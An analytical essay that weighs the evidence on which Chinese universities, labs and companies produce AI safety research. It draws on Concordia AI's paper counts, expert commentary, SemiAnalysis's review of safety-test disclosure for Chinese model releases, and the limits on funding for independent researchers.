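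None of Sixth Tone, EconoTimes or Maxwell objects to Concordia's way of counting, though EconoTimes cautions that a count of publications does not reveal how much funding there is, or how many people work full-time on safety outside established institutions. Concordia has acknowledged other limits, such as the exclusion of papers on smaller models. The problems with anchor authors, with a database that covers an ever longer period and with full credit for joint papers are inferences from Concordia's published rules.

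### Specialists' views on who does the research

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that much of the new technical safety work came from groups at top-tier universities and relatively little from China's leading AI companies, unlike in the United States. He described Shanghai AI Lab as one of the country's most prolific producers of safety research.

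Sheehan's account fits Concordia's list from three months earlier, on which probably eight of the eleven groups were at universities. It is only partly independent confirmation, because Sheehan follows the same small community and could have read the list, although his article does not name Concordia. His account supports the view that universities lead, but it gives no numbers, and "top-tier universities" could mean three universities or twenty. It therefore can't be used to check whether three institutions wrote most of the papers.

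AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes Tsinghua as a top producer of safety-related research. This doesn't show how concentrated the research is, because a university could fit that description with 5% of the papers or with 25%.

Tsinghua's reputation also comes partly from its political role. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) drew on dozens of interviews for *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* and found that Tsinghua was the association's intellectual and organisational centre. The association's address and phone number are also at the university.

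This kind of influence doesn't closely track the number of papers. AI Frontiers names seven of the association's leaders and describes none of them as being from Peking University, which had two groups on Concordia's May 2024 list. According to Singer and colleagues, two of the association's members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, a government think tank), have done substantial work on testing models. Neither was on that list, which is based on papers, and an institute can test many models without publishing much.

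*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a more recent collection of observations from Shanghai's annual World AI Conference, suggests that cities divide the work. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, saw Shanghai AI Lab building much of the technical infrastructure for testing advanced models, while institutes in Beijing worked out which risks to test for and how to fit them into governance. If he is right, who leads depends on the kind of work, and a count of technical papers will tend to favour the kind done in Shanghai.

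### What a second count would need

All of this is expert judgement. A second count of papers, independent of Concordia, would be better evidence. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, for example, compiles statistics on AI research by country and subject. But national totals don't show which institutions wrote the papers, so they can't be used to test the popular claim about concentration.

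The second count would also have to use a similar definition of safety. If it included papers on small vision models, which Concordia leaves out, the research could look spread across many institutions even if three of them wrote most of the papers on large language models, and neither count would be wrong.

Concordia's own database could be used to test the claim more quickly. The version released with the May 2024 edition is public and has separate tabs for papers, groups and the method. Someone could note the Chinese institutions on each paper, split the credit for joint papers equally, and add up the results for Peking University, Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab. Repeating the count with full credit for every institution would show how much the result depends on joint papers. With about 132 papers, this would take a few days and would settle the claim for that period and that definition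 of safety, but not for 2026.

### Papers and products

Even a perfect count of papers would show little about how carefully Chinese companies test the models they release. To examine this directly, SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun.

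China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports the results, summarising a Reuters story. SemiAnalysis found published safety results that it could match to the specific model for 31 releases. Only nine releases, or 1.1% of the total, had these results available by launch day, so users could have had the other 22 models before seeing their results. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, and some disclosure but no model-specific result for the remaining 13.

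Companies may have tested many of these models privately, since Chinese regulators require safety or security assessments of some AI services. However, Sheehan notes that the early rules of this kind aimed to stop the spread of politically sensitive or otherwise unlawful content. A company could pass such an assessment without checking whether its model helps with cyberattacks.

The 3.6% figure may also make the companies look worse than they are. The nine developers averaged 95 releases each, so the total probably includes many minor versions and sizes of the same model. A developer that publishes a thorough test of its main model and then releases nine small variants without further tests would score 10%. China Economic Review gives no comparable figure for American developers, so it can't show whether Chinese companies are unusual. Still, nine results available by launch is very few for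 almost six years of releases.

SemiAnalysis and Concordia mostly looked at different organisations. Of the nine developers, only ByteDance has a group on Concordia's May 2024 list, and the researchers behind that group's safety work were in the United States. The universities and Shanghai AI Lab write most of the papers Concordia highlights, while other organisations build most of the products people use. So published research can increase even when there is very little published testing.

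Other evidence also suggests that companies give safety research a low priority. After meetings at the 2026 conference, Alvin Wang Graylin reported in Graylin and colleagues that China's frontier labs generally treated safety as compliance with government rules. Some of the people he spoke to blamed American limits on chip exports, which they said left less computing power for testing. That argument suits companies that want more chips, but testing does compete with training for the same hardware. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the international safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy too.

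Research groups also have trouble following through. In summer 2025, ChinAI's *Abandoned?* looked at what had become of three Chinese safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). One was Flames, which Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University's natural language processing group released in November 2023 to test how well a model's values match human ones. Ding was disappointed with the follow-through overall, but he recalled in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* that CAICT's benchmark had clearly stood out for its regular updates.

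This matters because Concordia counts a benchmark paper the same whether or not anyone maintains the benchmark. Test questions quickly become less useful because developers can train on them and new models have abilities the questions don't cover. CAICT had the best record of updates but was not among the key groups, while Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan were.

### Does a lack of money keep research in universities?

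In an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk on 5 October 2026, Nick Corvino offered an explanation for the role of established institutions. He argued that independent safety researchers in China have few career options because philanthropy is limited and full-time posts are scarce. According to EconoTimes, he described their funding as "basically no money". He also argued that the rules for nonprofits favour work inside established institutions, and that commercial safety firms depend on finding paying customers.

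Under China's law on foreign nonprofits, a foreign foundation must either register an office in the country or file its activities through a Chinese partner. If it uses a partner, money for a temporary project must pass through the partner's bank account and be accounted for separately. A foundation that wants to support a few independent researchers this way therefore needs an organisation willing to take on the paperwork and the political risk. Universities are obvious candidates, but research that involves a university is no longer very independent.

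Some evidence from before Corvino's essay fits his account. *AI Safety in China: Part 2*, a forum post from May 2023, includes a guess that 10 to 20 people had AI safety jobs in China. Five months later, Concordia listed at least thirteen notable labs. Both could be right, because a professor who publishes on safety usually holds an ordinary academic post rather than a safety job. Fu Jie, a visiting scholar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, told Sixth Tone that he spent less than 30% of his time on safety, partly because of a lack of funding. Independent researchers have no academic salary to support such part-time work, so they need funding for their living costs.

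The available donation figures cannot be used to test the argument because they don't list AI safety separately. Tsinghua's Institute for Philanthropy and the data firm Yishan estimated that Chinese social organisations and Red Cross bodies received 151 billion yuan in money and goods in 2023, more than three quarters of it from companies. Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan. A thousandth of that would have paid 29 researchers 500,000 yuan each, but the published totals don't show whether AI safety received that much or nothing.

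Corvino's argument plausibly explains why so few independent groups exist. It explains Concordia's figures less well, because universities have students, computing equipment and a promotion system that rewards publication, so they would probably lead a count of technical papers even if charitable money were plentiful. The argument also doesn't explain why one university publishes more than another, which is what the popular claim is about.

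Better evidence would start with the funders listed in the acknowledgements of Chinese safety papers. A comparison with the United States would also help. Corvino's explanation becomes more convincing if independent nonprofits there write a much larger share of safety papers and depend on donations to do it.

### Observer and participant

Concordia AI also takes part in the field it reports on. Its newsletter lists supporting AI safety communities in China among its activities, and China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) describes it as a bridging organisation between China and the US. In July 2025, it published a framework for managing frontier AI risks with Shanghai AI Lab, one of the groups counted in its reports. AI Frontiers reports that the two also used this framework in a published analysis of the risks from various Chinese and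 foreign models. Concordia now runs its own platform for monitoring such risks. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, spoke at Concordia's safety forum in July 2026.

Concordia might be generous to a partner when it decides which papers to count. It also has an interest in the field being active, because foreign labs have less reason to invite Concordia as a guide to Chinese safety research if there is little of it. Both concerns are inferences from Concordia's position, not accusations made in the coverage of its reports.

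Concordia's written rule and public database are a good answer to much of this, because outsiders can check the list of groups. Concordia had also listed Shanghai AI Lab in October 2023 and May 2024, well before the joint framework, so that project cannot explain why the lab was included.

Before the rule applies, Concordia uses some judgement in deciding whether a paper is relevant to safety and whether the Chinese contribution is substantial. An outsider could check these decisions by sampling borderline papers, hiding the authors' institutions and reapplying the written criteria. If Shanghai AI Lab's papers passed about as often as before, relative to everyone else's, there would be little reason to suspect favouritism.
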